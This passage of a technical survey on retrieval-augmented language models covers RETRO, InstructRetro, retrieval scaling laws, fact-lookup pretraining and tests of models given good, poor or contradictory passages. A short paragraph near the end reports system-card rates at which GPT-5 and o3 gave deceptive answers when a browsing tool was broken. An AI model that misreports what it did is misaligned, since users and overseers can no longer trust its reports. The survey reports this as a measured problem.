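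The decoder might instead have become better in general. NVIDIA has some evidence on this from MT-Bench, in which another language model grades answers to chat questions from 1 to 10. For this test, NVIDIA instruction-tuned both decoders on a different dataset and ran InstructRetro without its encoder. InstructRetro averaged 6.70 and the control 6.44. Its largest gains were in mathematics (2.35 to 3.15), writing (8.15 to 8.85) and reasoning (4.75 to 5.40). Extraction, the task of pulling information out of a given text, barely changed (6.75 to 6.80), and coding got worse (4.10 to 3.40).

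This pattern fits a general improvement better than an improvement in reading, but the evidence is weak because MT-Bench has only ten questions in each category. The gains on fifteen tasks could also reflect chance differences between the two training runs, because NVIDIA trained only one model of each kind at this size.

Opening the gate also added nothing. The tests may not have needed CCA, since the prompt already contained the five best passages, including the two given to the encoder, which therefore probably added no new information. The decoder had also been instruction-tuned with the gate closed, so opening it brought back layers that the decoder had not used while learning to answer questions. Wang and colleagues favour this second explanation and recommend bypassing the encoder to match the tuning.

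CCA may also be a poor way to give the model facts. In NVIDIA's earlier question-answering tests, Wang and colleagues raised RETRO's score on Natural Questions by 13.2 points by moving one passage from the encoder to the prompt. The 48-billion-parameter model was never tested with passages supplied through the encoder alone.

One could test these explanations by asking both finished models the same questions with and without passages. If InstructRetro led only with passages, its decoder would have become better at using them. If it led by as much without them, the improvement would be general or due to chance, and repeating the training several times with smaller models would show how much results vary by chance. Measuring perplexity with the gate closed would also help. DeepMind found that unfreezing the decoder made this score worse, so NVIDIA's decoder may be worse at predicting text on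 its own even if it is better at using passages.

To test whether CCA is useful, one could tune a copy of the model with the gate open and relevant passages fed to the encoder. The tests would then supply passages through the encoder only, through the prompt only, or through both with different passages in each. If the encoder alone did little better than no passages, CCA would not be delivering the facts. If different passages in both places beat the prompt alone, CCA would be working, and NVIDIA's original tests would have failed to show it.

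The most informative control would repeat the last 100 billion tokens of training with the same neighbours placed in the GPT model's ordinary input. If that model did as well as InstructRetro, the benefit would come from training with related text, and a developer could get it without an encoder or CCA. Wang and colleagues report no such controls, although they call for instruction tuning with the encoder switched on.

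### What became of the architecture

NVIDIA released the weights of the tuned model. In its model card, Wang and colleagues describe the 48-billion-parameter model as the largest language model pretrained with retrieval as of December 2023. For a while, NVIDIA also supported RETRO in Megatron Core, its library for training large models. In July 2024, it listed RETRO with GPT, BERT and T5 among the popular designs that developers could build with the library. According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, version 0.7.0 of the library extended a method of saving large models in parts to cover RETRO. In mid-2024, NVIDIA offered only one ready-made RETRO configuration in its NeMo framework, with 300 million parameters.

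NVIDIA's library still contained the RETRO code at the end of 2025. The documentation page *core.models.retro.model* describes a RETRO class that reuses most of the GPT code and adds an embedding of the neighbours' tokens. The companion page for version 0.15.0, *core.models.retro.decoder_attention*, covers the CCA layer. Version 0.18.0, released in June 2026, removed much old code, including the earlier BERT, T5 and REALM models, but its release notes do not list RETRO among the deletions.

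NVIDIA no longer seems to promote the design. The front page of its code repository, *Megatron-LM and Megatron Core*, has news up to March 2026 about models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 but does not mention RETRO. According to NVIDIA, an early release of Megatron Bridge, its newer collection of training recipes, supported Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mamba models. In July 2026, NVIDIA still offered an 8-billion-parameter RETRO model for download. The instructions use a separate branch of the code and a software image from September 2023. According to the download page, users can remove the encoder and get comparable results.

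It is uncertain whether any model released in 2025 or 2026 reads a text database through CCA. NVIDIA's 8-billion and 48-billion-parameter models both come from the 2023 work, and the leading AI companies publish too little about their models' internal design to rule out its use in other models. Researchers still use CCA on a small scale, as Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann did in their 2025 overlap experiments. Developers of large models have less reason to adopt it after NVIDIA's result. They can put passages in the prompt of any model without extra layers or a search every 64 tokens, and in the only published comparison at 48 billion parameters, adding the encoder to this approach did not improve results.

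## Later pretraining experiments that control what is stored where

NVIDIA's comparison at 48 billion parameters used only one pair of models. Later researchers have mostly trained or tested many ordinary models, supplying passages in the prompt instead of through chunked cross-attention (CCA). This lets them separately vary model size, the amount of training text, the contents of the database, and whether the model has already trained on those contents.

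### A scaling law that includes the database

*To Memorize or to Retrieve* trained models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. The retrieval databases came from the same web collection, usually from documents the model had not trained on. Each model's largest database held 20 tokens per parameter, except for the 3-billion-parameter model, whose database held at most 20 billion tokens. For each question, a search added five 900-token passages to the prompt.

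The main measure is the perplexity of the correct answer, calculated per character from the probability that the model gives to the answer's text. A value of 1 would mean certainty. The researchers fitted this formula to the results of each of nine benchmarks:

L = A (N/10⁹)^(−α) + B (D/10⁹)^(−β) + L₀ − C (N/10⁹)^(−δ) ((D/N)/10)^(−ζ) log(1 + η R/10⁹)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L | perplexity of the correct answer |
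| N | parameters in the model |
| D | tokens of training text |
| R | tokens in the database |
| A and α | the part of the perplexity due to limited model size, and how fast it shrinks as the model grows |
| B and β | the part due to limited training text, and how fast it shrinks with more text |
| L₀ | the perplexity left over with an unlimited model and unlimited training text |
| C | the overall size of the gain from retrieval |
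| δ | how the gain depends on model size (if positive, smaller models gain more) |
| ζ | how the gain depends on training tokens per parameter (if positive, less trained models gain more) |
| η | how early the gain sets in as the database grows |

The first three terms are a standard scaling law for models without retrieval. The last term subtracts the gain from the database. Both δ and ζ were positive on seven of the nine benchmarks. On Natural Questions δ was 0.604, so with the same number of training tokens per parameter, a model a tenth of the size gains about four times as much from the same database.

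The law's average error was 6.3% on results left out of the fit. A simpler law, in which every model gains the same amount from a given database, had an error of 7.0%. Letting the gain depend on model size and training therefore improves the predictions only modestly.

In the fit, η reached the highest value the researchers allowed, one million. At that value the gain grows with the logarithm of the database's size, so each doubling adds the same amount. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens of training text, using the constants for Natural Questions and reading the logarithm as natural, a database of 1 billion tokens lowers perplexity by 0.0132 × ln(10⁶), or about 0.18, and one of 20 billion tokens lowers it by about 0.22. In the measurements, a database with one token per parameter already gave a median of 91% of the largest gain.

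Facts in the database probably don't explain such an early gain. For the smallest model, one token per parameter is a database of 30 million tokens, or about 33,000 passages. That many random web passages can't contain the answers to most of the questions people type into Google. The researchers found that the retrieved text often matched the topic of a question but did not reliably contain the answer. Some of the gain may therefore come from topical vocabulary, or from having more text in the prompt. A control with randomly chosen passages would help separate these effects.

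The researchers also calculated how many training tokens each database token could replace. Above roughly 5 training tokens per parameter, one database token could replace more than one training token, because training on more text helped so little at that point. This comparison ignores compute. Their search model has 8 billion parameters, so turning 20 billion tokens into vectors took about a quarter of the compute needed to train the 3-billion-parameter model. For the 30-million-parameter model, creating vectors for its much smaller database took 12 times as much compute as training.

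### Likelier answers and correct answers

Fitting the same law to error rates, which was possible for six multiple-choice benchmarks, reversed the pattern. Larger and more heavily trained models gained more correct answers from retrieval on all six, whereas smaller models had gained more in likelihood on five of them.

The two results are compatible. A passage on the right topic can make both the correct answer and the wrong ones more probable, and a model's choice improves only if the correct answer gains more. The researchers found that the reversal appears once the measure compares the correct answer with the alternatives. Small models apparently pick up the topic of a passage but not which answer it supports.

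The researchers left Natural Questions and SimpleQA, a set of deliberately hard factual questions from OpenAI, out of the accuracy results because the models' exact-match scores on them varied too little between configurations to fit a stable law. Of the nine benchmarks, these two come closest to measuring factual accuracy. The finding that a small database gives 91% of the gain therefore applies to the likelihood of answers, and it doesn't show that a small database makes a model state more facts correctly.

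Retrieval corrected some individual answers. Asked for the year the first Australian prime minister was elected, a model answered 1977 without retrieval and 1901, the correct year, with retrieved passages. In other cases, retrieval replaced one wrong answer with another.

### Looking up text from the training data

A database can help because it contains text that the model was not trained on, or because it supplies text that the model was trained on but did not retain. To separate the two effects, the researchers built some databases from the model's own training documents. For models of 728 million to 3 billion parameters, these databases gave 72% to 92% of the gain from databases of new documents. The advantage of new documents was largest for models with few training tokens per parameter and generally approached zero as that ratio increased.

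So most of the benefit comes from retrieving text when answering. This fits NVIDIA's replication of RETRO, which used the training corpus as the database and still lowered perplexity by 15% to 27%.

Fang and colleagues measured the same effect, retrieval from a model's own pretraining data, on the MMLU exam questions and in much larger models. To put the gain in terms of compute, they fitted a curve to the accuracy of the models without retrieval,

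accuracy = 0.25 + 0.6907 / (1 + exp(−0.7968 (log₁₀ x − log₁₀ (2.48 × 10²²)))),

where x is the number of arithmetic operations used in pretraining and 0.25 is the score for guessing. They then read off how much compute an ordinary model would need to match each model with retrieval:

| Parameters | MMLU without retrieval | MMLU with retrieval | Compute an ordinary model would need |
|---|---|---|---|
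| 6.4 billion | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 times as much |
| 12.6 billion | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 times |
| 23.3 billion | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 times |
| 36.8 billion | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 times |
| 77.8 billion | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 times |

The average is 4.86. The last figure is less certain than the others because it comes from extending the curve to almost three times the compute of the largest model tested. The smaller models had trained on only part of the collection, so some of the text they retrieved was not in their training data. But the MMLU results were similar when Fang and colleagues limited the database to about the amount of text each model had trained on.

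The accuracy gain falls from 11.9 to 5.5 percentage points as the models grow, whereas in the experiments with 30 million to 3 billion parameters, larger models gained more. Both results could be true if very small models can't use the passages well and very large ones already know more of the answers. The two studies used different benchmarks and search models, so this explanation is only a guess.

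Retrieval helped with more than recall. On MMLU, its benefit was equivalent to using 6.2 times the compute on average in science and mathematics subjects, compared with 2.5 times in the humanities. Fang and colleagues suggest that retrieved text may also act as additional processing by giving the model worked material to reason from. A gain on MMLU is therefore weaker evidence of better factual recall than it might seem.

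### Why RETRO's gain came at the largest database sizes

On C4 web pages, most of RETRO's gain came from the last fivefold increase in its database, to 1.75 trillion tokens. This does not necessarily conflict with the 91% gain at one token per parameter in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, because the two experiments cover mostly different database sizes. That paper's databases stop at 20 billion tokens, and DeepMind's start at 2 billion. Between those two sizes, DeepMind's curve is nearly flat too.

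The 91% is also a share of the largest gain the researchers measured, so it would have been lower if they had tested larger databases. If their fitted law held at 1.75 trillion tokens, which is far outside their data, one token per parameter would give a 1-billion-parameter model about 65% of the gain.

The difference in range doesn't explain why small databases helped with questions from the start and did almost nothing for RETRO on web pages. The best evidence on this comes from Shao and colleagues, who tested questions and running text with the same model, the same search system and the same database of 1.4 trillion tokens. Wikipedia accounts for about 2% of their full collection. The table compares the better of two Wikipedia copies with the whole collection, for Llama-2 7B:

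| Test | No retrieval | Wikipedia only | Full database | Share of the gain from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (correct) | 26.6% | 34.6% | 34.6% | 100% |
| TriviaQA (correct) | 64.1% | 72.9% | 77.0% | 68% |
| MMLU (correct) | 45.8% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 71% |
| Web text (perplexity) | 4.09 | 3.99 | 3.50 | 17% |
| Scientific papers (perplexity) | 7.18 | 7.08 | 6.57 | 16% |

The kind of test explains much of the disagreement. A factual question needs only one passage that states the answer, and an encyclopedia often has it. Natural Questions especially favours Wikipedia because its reference answers come from there. Perplexity on a web page depends on every word, and no small collection contains text that resembles most web pages.

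A small database is enough only if it contains the right text. When Shao and colleagues used random samples of their whole collection, scores on Natural Questions and TriviaQA kept rising as the sample grew to the full 1.4 trillion tokens. Content also mattered when Fang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where it scored 1.5% without retrieval and 74.0% with it. Retrieving from a widely used copy of Wikipedia gave 55.4%, while a newer copy that the team extracted itself, keeping more of the tables and information boxes, gave 69.0%. Adding all their other sources, more than a trillion tokens, raised that only to 73.7%, whereas adding the web pages that the benchmark cites raised it to 85.2%.

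Overlap between the retrieved documents and the test text is the other main cause. Shao and colleagues compared three ways of removing copies of the test text from the retrieved documents. Their standard filter for running text drops any document that shares 32 consecutive words with the test text, and their strictest drops any that shares 8. Perplexity was much better with no filter and got worse as the filter became stricter, so they conclude that retrieval improves prediction mainly through shared wording. Some benefit remained even with the strictest filter. On Natural Questions, the choice of filter made little difference.

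Shao and colleagues also found that limiting the length of a shared run of text is critical for removing near-identical documents. DeepMind's filter had no such limit, so leftover near-copies could have produced the late, steep gain that RETRO showed on C4, because a larger database contains more of them.

Design differences such as CCA and the untrained BERT search probably matter less. Shao and colleagues used neither, and perplexity on web text still kept falling as the database grew to 1.4 trillion tokens, so neither is needed to explain why the largest databases helped most. Both could still have contributed to the flat start of RETRO's curve. RETRO receives 256 retrieved tokens per chunk, chosen by comparing averaged BERT vectors, while the small models in *To Memorize or to Retrieve* received up to about 4,000 tokens of passages, found by a search model much larger than they were.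 A better search can find a useful passage in a smaller collection, if the collection contains one.

The C4 curve is thus a poor guide to how large a database should be for factual accuracy, and the question-answering results from Shao and colleagues are a better one. With fewer than 100 billion tokens in the database, Llama-2 7B with retrieval did better on both Natural Questions and TriviaQA than the 13-billion-parameter version without it. None of these models had trained with retrieval. The Pythia models, which were trained on less and poorer text than the newer OLMo models, also gained from retrieval along a similar curve on both question sets, although they stayed near chance on MMLU. Shao and colleagues infer that a model learns to extract a stated fact from a passage early in training.

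### Hiding looked-up facts from the training loss

RETRO's training does nothing to discourage memorisation. The loss counts every token, including those that the retrieved text already contains, so storing them in the weights still lowers the loss. This probably explains why RETRO[OFF] predicted C4 as well as DeepMind's baseline. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues at Cornell University changed the loss to discourage the model from storing facts in its weights.

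GPT-4o first marked facts in a small set of documents, each as an entity, a relation and a value, such as "Napoleon", "Birth Date" and "August 15, 1769". A smaller model trained on these examples then marked the whole training corpus, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced a database of 54.6 million facts. The training text includes a lookup before each marked value. For example, the words "Napoleon was born on" are followed by a query containing "Napoleon" and "Birth Date", then the value returned by the database, then the date again as part of the original sentence.

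The loss is

loss = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens),

where xₜ is the token at position t. The factor mₜ is 0 for the returned value and the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 for everything else. The model therefore learns to write the query, but it has no incentive to predict the value that the database returns. The date in the sentence still counts towards the loss, but by then the model can copy it from a few tokens back. When the model generates text, it writes a query of this kind whenever it has learned to expect a fact, and the system inserts the stored value that matches best.

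Zhao and colleagues trained ordinary models of the same design on the same text for comparison. They measured accuracy with FactScore, which splits a generated biography into single claims and reports the share that a trusted source supports. T-REx asks the model to complete a factual sentence, and PopQA asks about little-known people and things. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, the conference version of the paper, report these results:

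| Model | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 176 million parameters, ordinary | 10.1 | 46.3 | 24.6 |
| 176 million, with lookup | 30.6 | 54.1 | 49.6 |
| 382 million, ordinary | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| 382 million, with lookup | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |

The 382-million-parameter model with lookup comes close to Llama 2 7B on FactScore and T-REx and does much better on PopQA. The gain in free text is far larger than the one NVIDIA found for RETRO on FactualityPrompts, and it did not come from making fewer claims. Biographies from the smaller lookup model contained 31.4 claims on average, compared with 23.7 for its ordinary counterpart.

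Some of the conditions favoured lookup. The database came from Wikipedia, which the checker also uses as evidence. In the biography test, the team raised the probability of the markers that start a lookup, so the models searched more often than they otherwise would have. Even with the best of these small models, about two thirds of the claims in the biographies lacked support.

With the database switched off, the 382-million-parameter model's FactScore fell to 12.8 and its T-REx score to 38.5, compared with 52.0 on T-REx for the ordinary model. Its weights therefore hold fewer facts than the ordinary model's. The Cornell model depends on its database for much of what it states, whereas RETRO also stores its knowledge in its weights and can work without its database. A developer can therefore delete a fact from the Cornell model by deleting its database entry. In a test with fictional authors,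 this removed the chosen facts without harming the model's other answers.

### Lookup compared with passages in the prompt

The Cornell team also compared its 355-million-parameter model with ordinary retrieval in the prompt, using four Wikipedia passages chosen by shared words. In the 2025 version, the table comparing the two methods labels the baseline "standard", the name the paper uses for models that the team trained itself on Wikipedia. But its scores are those of the GPT-2 model that OpenAI released in 2019. The 2026 version corrects the label. These are the scores, with the team's own ordinary model added from another table in the same paper:

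| Model, 355 million parameters | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 | 15.2 | 28.4 | 19.1 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 with passages in the prompt | 20.1 | 75.8 | 37.5 |
| Cornell's ordinary model | 14.4 | 44.9 | 21.4 |
| Cornell's model with lookup | 23.9 | 58.7 | 52.0 |

The comparison therefore changes both the retrieval method and the pretraining data. OpenAI's model trained on general web pages, while Cornell's trained on eight passes through Wikipedia. On T-REx, Cornell's ordinary model beats OpenAI's by 16.5 points without retrieval. Giving the same passages to Cornell's ordinary model would have been a fairer test, and might well have narrowed or reversed the 3.8-point lead on FactScore.

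Retrieval in the prompt clearly performed best on T-REx. Zhao and colleagues explain that the sentences in this benchmark come word for word from Wikipedia, so a search of Wikipedia finds almost every one. The results do not establish that learning to look facts up during pretraining is better than adding passages to a finished model's prompt.

### Searching with the model's own vectors

A query made of an entity and a relation works only for facts that fit that form. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Cornell, removed this restriction. Its database stores spans of text copied word for word from the training documents. When the model writes a marker for an upcoming fact, the system searches with the model's internal vector at that point and inserts the best-matching span. The fact in the output is then a quotation from a document that a reader can look up.

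Training has two parts. The ordinary loss skips the tokens of every marked fact, so the model never learns to predict them. A second loss trains the search. For each fact, a separate model has written a question that the fact answers. If f is the model's vector at the marker and q its vector for that question, this loss is

−log [ exp(f·q/τ) / Σₖ exp(f·qₖ/τ) ],

averaged with the same calculation in the other direction, from question to fact. The sum runs over all the questions in the training batch, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates them. The loss is small when f lies closer to its own question than to the others. The total is the ordinary loss plus 0.25 times this one.

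These are the results for models of 360 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. SimpleQA Verified is a cleaned version of SimpleQA:

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.3 | 46.3 | 10.0 |
| Lookup by entity and relation | 15.6 | 26.6 | 5.6 | 47.4 | 22.9 |
| Lookup by vector | 31.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 | 47.4 | 34.2 |
| Lookup by vector, switched off | 6.0 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 27.4 | 18.7 |

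On the three sets of short questions, switching off the lookup removes essentially the whole gain, so the additional correct answers come from the database. On FactScore, the model still scores 18.7 without the lookup, against 10.0 for the ordinary model, so more than a third of the 24.2-point gain does not require the database. A model that has not learned specific facts may write vaguer claims that are easier to support, and FactScore can't distinguish this from knowledge because it gives no credit for detail.

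A version of the model that also trained on 90 billion tokens of web text scored 21.7 on SimpleQA Verified. Feldman and colleagues note that this is higher than the score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger Anthropic model from 2025. But the benchmark's designers intended it to measure what a model knows without searching, and the Cornell model searches 240 million stored facts. Feldman and colleagues also ran a more useful comparison, with an ordinary model that uses retrieval, and concluded that the two methods complement each other.

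The experiments also support the explanation for the two findings on database size. Feldman and colleagues enlarged the database from 240 million Wikipedia entries to 2.2 billion entries that included web text. Perplexity got slightly worse on simplified Wikipedia articles, whose facts the smaller database already covered, but improved substantially on held-out web pages.

Most of the model's remaining mistakes on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong fact. Fewer came from failing to search, and the model rarely misused the right fact once it had retrieved it. Wrong retrievals are a serious problem in this design because the system inserts the retrieved span unchanged, so the output accurately quotes a fact about the wrong subject. RETRO can make the same kind of error by copying a name from a passage about a different football final.

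Other recent designs put the lookup inside the network. Feldman and colleagues group DeepSeek's Engram, from 2026, with methods that add learned memories to a model, and note that these methods can improve prediction or factual accuracy. The stored entries are numbers adjusted in training, so nobody can read a fact in them or correct it directly. Such a model may state more facts correctly, but its lookup returns no text to check its statements against.

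## Tests of models given good, poor or no retrieved text

When a model retrieves readable text, researchers can change the text and see whether the answers change. The weights stay the same, so any difference comes from the text. A comparison between two models, such as RETRO and its baseline, also reflects differences in size and training. Changing the text is also the most direct way to find unsupported answers, because the researchers know what the text contained. If the text lacked the answer and the model gave one anyway, the answer came from the weights or a guess.

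Most of this work uses ordinary models with retrieved text in the prompt, so it only partly applies to RETRO. RETRO's weights hold about as much knowledge as an ordinary model's, so that knowledge can conflict with the retrieved text too. But RETRO receives the text through cross-attention, which in NVIDIA's question-answering tests worked less well than putting it in the prompt, so RETRO's percentages may differ. Irrelevant text may harm RETRO less, because it trained on neighbours of mixed quality. NVIDIA's GPT models, by contrast, fell to chance level on one benchmark when given a raw neighbour.

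### Helpful text against none

In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) tested four of Alibaba's Qwen 3 models on PopQA questions about little-known subjects. Each model answered the questions once closed-book and once with a list of facts about the subject in its prompt. The facts came from YAGO, a knowledge base that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object (for example, Paris, population, 2,047,602).

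| Qwen 3 model | Correct, closed-book | Correct, with facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 16.4% | 54.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 22.3% | 55.0% |
| 4 billion | 23.4% | 56.2% |
| 8 billion | 27.3% | 58.7% |

The smallest model with the facts got twice as many answers right as the largest model without them. The conditions were favourable because PopQA's questions come from the Wikidata knowledge base, which YAGO also draws on. Even with the facts, the largest model missed 41% of the questions. Facts missing from the knowledge base can't explain all of these errors, because KARLA, the researchers' own system, reached 80.6% with the same model size and knowledge base. KARLA is a fine-tuned Qwen model that, much like the Cornell models, writes a query when it needs a fact and continues from the value the system inserts.

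Search also helps stronger models with longer answers. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI had its models write biographies, then used o3 to split them into claims and check the claims on the web. The charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* give the share of claims that were false. With search, it fell from 3.7% to 1.0% for the thinking version of GPT-5, and from 24.2% to between 5% and 6% for the older o3. Search cut the error rate by about three quarters for both models, but GPT-5 without search still had a lower error rate than o3 with it. The checker used the same web as the models, which probably favours search somewhat.

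Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 with search had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five fields, including law, finance and current events.

### Popular subjects and misleading passages

Retrieval helps more with obscure subjects than with well-known ones. Mallen, Asai and colleagues tested this in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) with PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions they wrote from Wikidata facts. They measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Without retrieved text, a model with 6 billion parameters correctly answered 15% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 answered 19%. A model with 2.7 billion parameters beat that GPT-3 score when given one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph in its prompt. On questions about popular subjects, the paragraph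 helped GPT-3 little and sometimes lowered its accuracy.

To find out why, Mallen and colleagues sorted all the questions by whether GPT-3 answered correctly with and without the paragraph, and checked how often the paragraph contained the answer:

| Without the paragraph | With the paragraph | Share of questions | Paragraph contained the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 24% | 83% |
| right | wrong | 10% | 14% |
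| wrong | right | 17% | 88% |
| wrong | wrong | 49% | 11% |

These figures imply that GPT-3's accuracy rose from about 51% to 84% on questions where the paragraph contained the answer. On the others it fell from about 22% to 10%, so an unhelpful paragraph roughly halved the number of questions GPT-3 answered correctly.

The researchers addressed this by searching only when the subject's popularity was below a threshold. Their best version answered 46.5% of questions correctly, 5.3 percentage points more than the best method that treated all questions alike. RETRO instead searches after every chunk, although it can learn during training to give a poor passage little weight.

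### Text that lacks the answer

Mallen and colleagues counted only correct answers, so a refusal scored the same as a false statement. This kind of scoring can hide large differences in error rates, as OpenAI's SimpleQA results without web access show. The mini version of GPT-5's thinking model answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, while the older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. By subtraction, GPT-5 mini left about half of the questions unanswered and o4-mini only 1%. Abstention, or declining to answer, is the right response when neither the model's weights nor the retrieved text contains the fact.

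Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, studied whether models abstain when their retrieved text is inadequate. They call a text sufficient for a question if a plausible answer can be drawn from the information in it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory had the Room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage that explains what a 404 error is and what causes it is highly relevant but insufficient, because it does not name the laboratory. A passage that names the wrong laboratory would be sufficient, because the definition does not require the answer to be correct.

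People labelled 115 difficult questions, each with its text, and Joren and colleagues gave them to five models from 2024. The text was sufficient for 63 questions and insufficient for 52. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers:

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
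|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

With insufficient text, the models abstained at least half the time. When Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet did answer, about four in five answers were wrong. Each question accounts for almost two percentage points in this group, so small differences between models mean little.

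A model can give more wrong answers with insufficient text than with none. Rashtchian and Juan, who worked on the same study, report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrong with no text and 66.1% wrong when the text was insufficient. The second figure covers only the questions with insufficient text, which may be harder, but this can't explain the whole rise. At least 22.6% of the questions in the study's three standard question sets had insufficient text. Even if all of Gemma's wrong answers without text had been to these questions, it would have got at most about 45% of them wrong without text.

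On the standard sets, the largest models also answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the text did not fully support the answer. Joren and colleagues think the models mostly knew these answers from pretraining. In other cases, the model could guess, for example, which of two bands has more members, or combine a partial clue with its own knowledge.

The study also followed one small model, Mistral 7B, from no text to retrieved text to fine-tuning. These are the results on Musique, whose questions require combining two to four facts:

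| Mistral 7B | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 6.6% | 29.8% | 63.6% |
| Passages in the prompt | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| Passages, fine-tuned on correct answers | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% |
| Passages, fine-tuned with "I don't know" as a fifth of the answers | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% |

The passages more than quadrupled the number of correct answers but lowered the share of wrong ones by only 4.2 points, because most of the added correct answers replaced abstentions. On the easier questions of HotPotQA, the passages reduced wrong answers more, from 60.4% to 44.2%. Fine-tuning on correct answers eliminated abstentions, and replacing some of the training answers with "I don't know" restored few of them. Joren and colleagues warn that the fine-tuning was unstable, with very different results at different stages.

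This matters for RETRO because DeepMind fine-tuned it on Natural Questions, where the training questions come with answers. If that had the same effect, RETRO almost never abstained. Nearly all of the 54.5% of its responses that failed exact match would then have been definite answers, some of them correct but worded differently.

Models can also fail to abstain when no document could contain the answer. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) asked models about things that do not exist. Granite-4-Tiny, a small IBM model, made up answers to 96.3% of these questions when given 128,000 tokens of documents. *KARLA* trained its models to answer from their weights when a query fails, and with an empty knowledge base its 8-billion-parameter model did no better on PopQA than the original Qwen model.

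Developers have reduced such behaviour with training aimed at it, which RETRO did not have. OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that it could not complete, including questions that required a broken search tool, and rewarded it for admitting this. In tests with a broken browsing tool, GPT-5's thinking version gave deceptive answers 11% of the time, compared with 61% for o3. GPT-5.2 did so 9.1% of the time. A developer can also add a check outside the model, which RETRO lacks too. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google system that compares the question with the retrieved passages, lists what is missing and searches again. It answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions correctly while choosing among four document collections.

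### Text that contradicts the weights

Crespin and colleagues also tested whether models follow text that contradicts what they learned in pretraining. They picked 400 subjects at four levels of popularity and gave each one all the facts of another subject of the same type. Paris, for example, might receive the population, area and location of London. They then asked 1,072 questions and counted an answer as correct if it matched the altered knowledge base. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with the altered facts in its prompt, and for KARLA at the same size:

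| Popularity of the subject | Facts in the prompt | KARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 89.1% | 97.3% |
| Second quarter | 93.2% | 95.9% |
| Third quarter | 92.3% | 95.6% |
| Highest quarter | 77.8% | 95.6% |
| All questions | 87.3% | 96.1% |

The model given altered facts in its prompt failed to use them most often for the best-known subjects. Sometimes it gave the real answer it had memorised, and sometimes a value that matched neither the altered facts nor reality. GPT-3 had the opposite problem with popular subjects, dropping a correct answer because of an unhelpful paragraph. The same system can have both problems, changing its answer because of irrelevant text in some cases and failing to use a clear correction in others.

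KARLA did better because it inserts the stored value directly into the text as the model writes. Its few errors came mostly from querying the wrong relation or subject. Nearly all of its answers counted as correct in this test were false about the real world, and it would repeat an accidental error in its knowledge base in the same way. Long and colleagues' Llama model, which was trained to copy, has the same weakness.

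RETRO is more like the model with facts in its prompt. Its decoder doesn't have to use a retrieved value, and it predicts every token by combining the retrieved passages with what its weights contain. It can depart from its sources even when they agree, as it did in the beaver sample.

### Can an updated database keep RETRO current?

Borgeaud and colleagues argue that retraining a large model regularly is too expensive, and that to keep a retrieval model up to date "it may be sufficient to update the retrieval database". They are right that updating the database takes much less compute than retraining. Because BERT is frozen, new text needs only one pass through it, and the existing keys remain valid. At the speed of NVIDIA's database build, computing new keys for a 4-billion-token copy of Wikipedia would take about 10 GPU hours, compared with the 70,000 that NVIDIA used to train its 48-billion-parameter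 model with retrieval.

Whether the answers would follow the update is a different question. Several experiments did change what RETRO could retrieve:

| Experiment | What changed | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, C4 | database size, from Wikipedia (4 billion tokens) to the full 1.75 trillion | bits-per-byte |
| DeepMind, Wikitext103 | Wikipedia, C4 or samples of MassiveText | perplexity |
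| DeepMind, Natural Questions | DPR's Wikipedia passages in place of RETRO's own search | exact match after fine-tuning |
| NVIDIA, TruthfulQA | Wikipedia in place of the pretraining database | multiple-choice scores |
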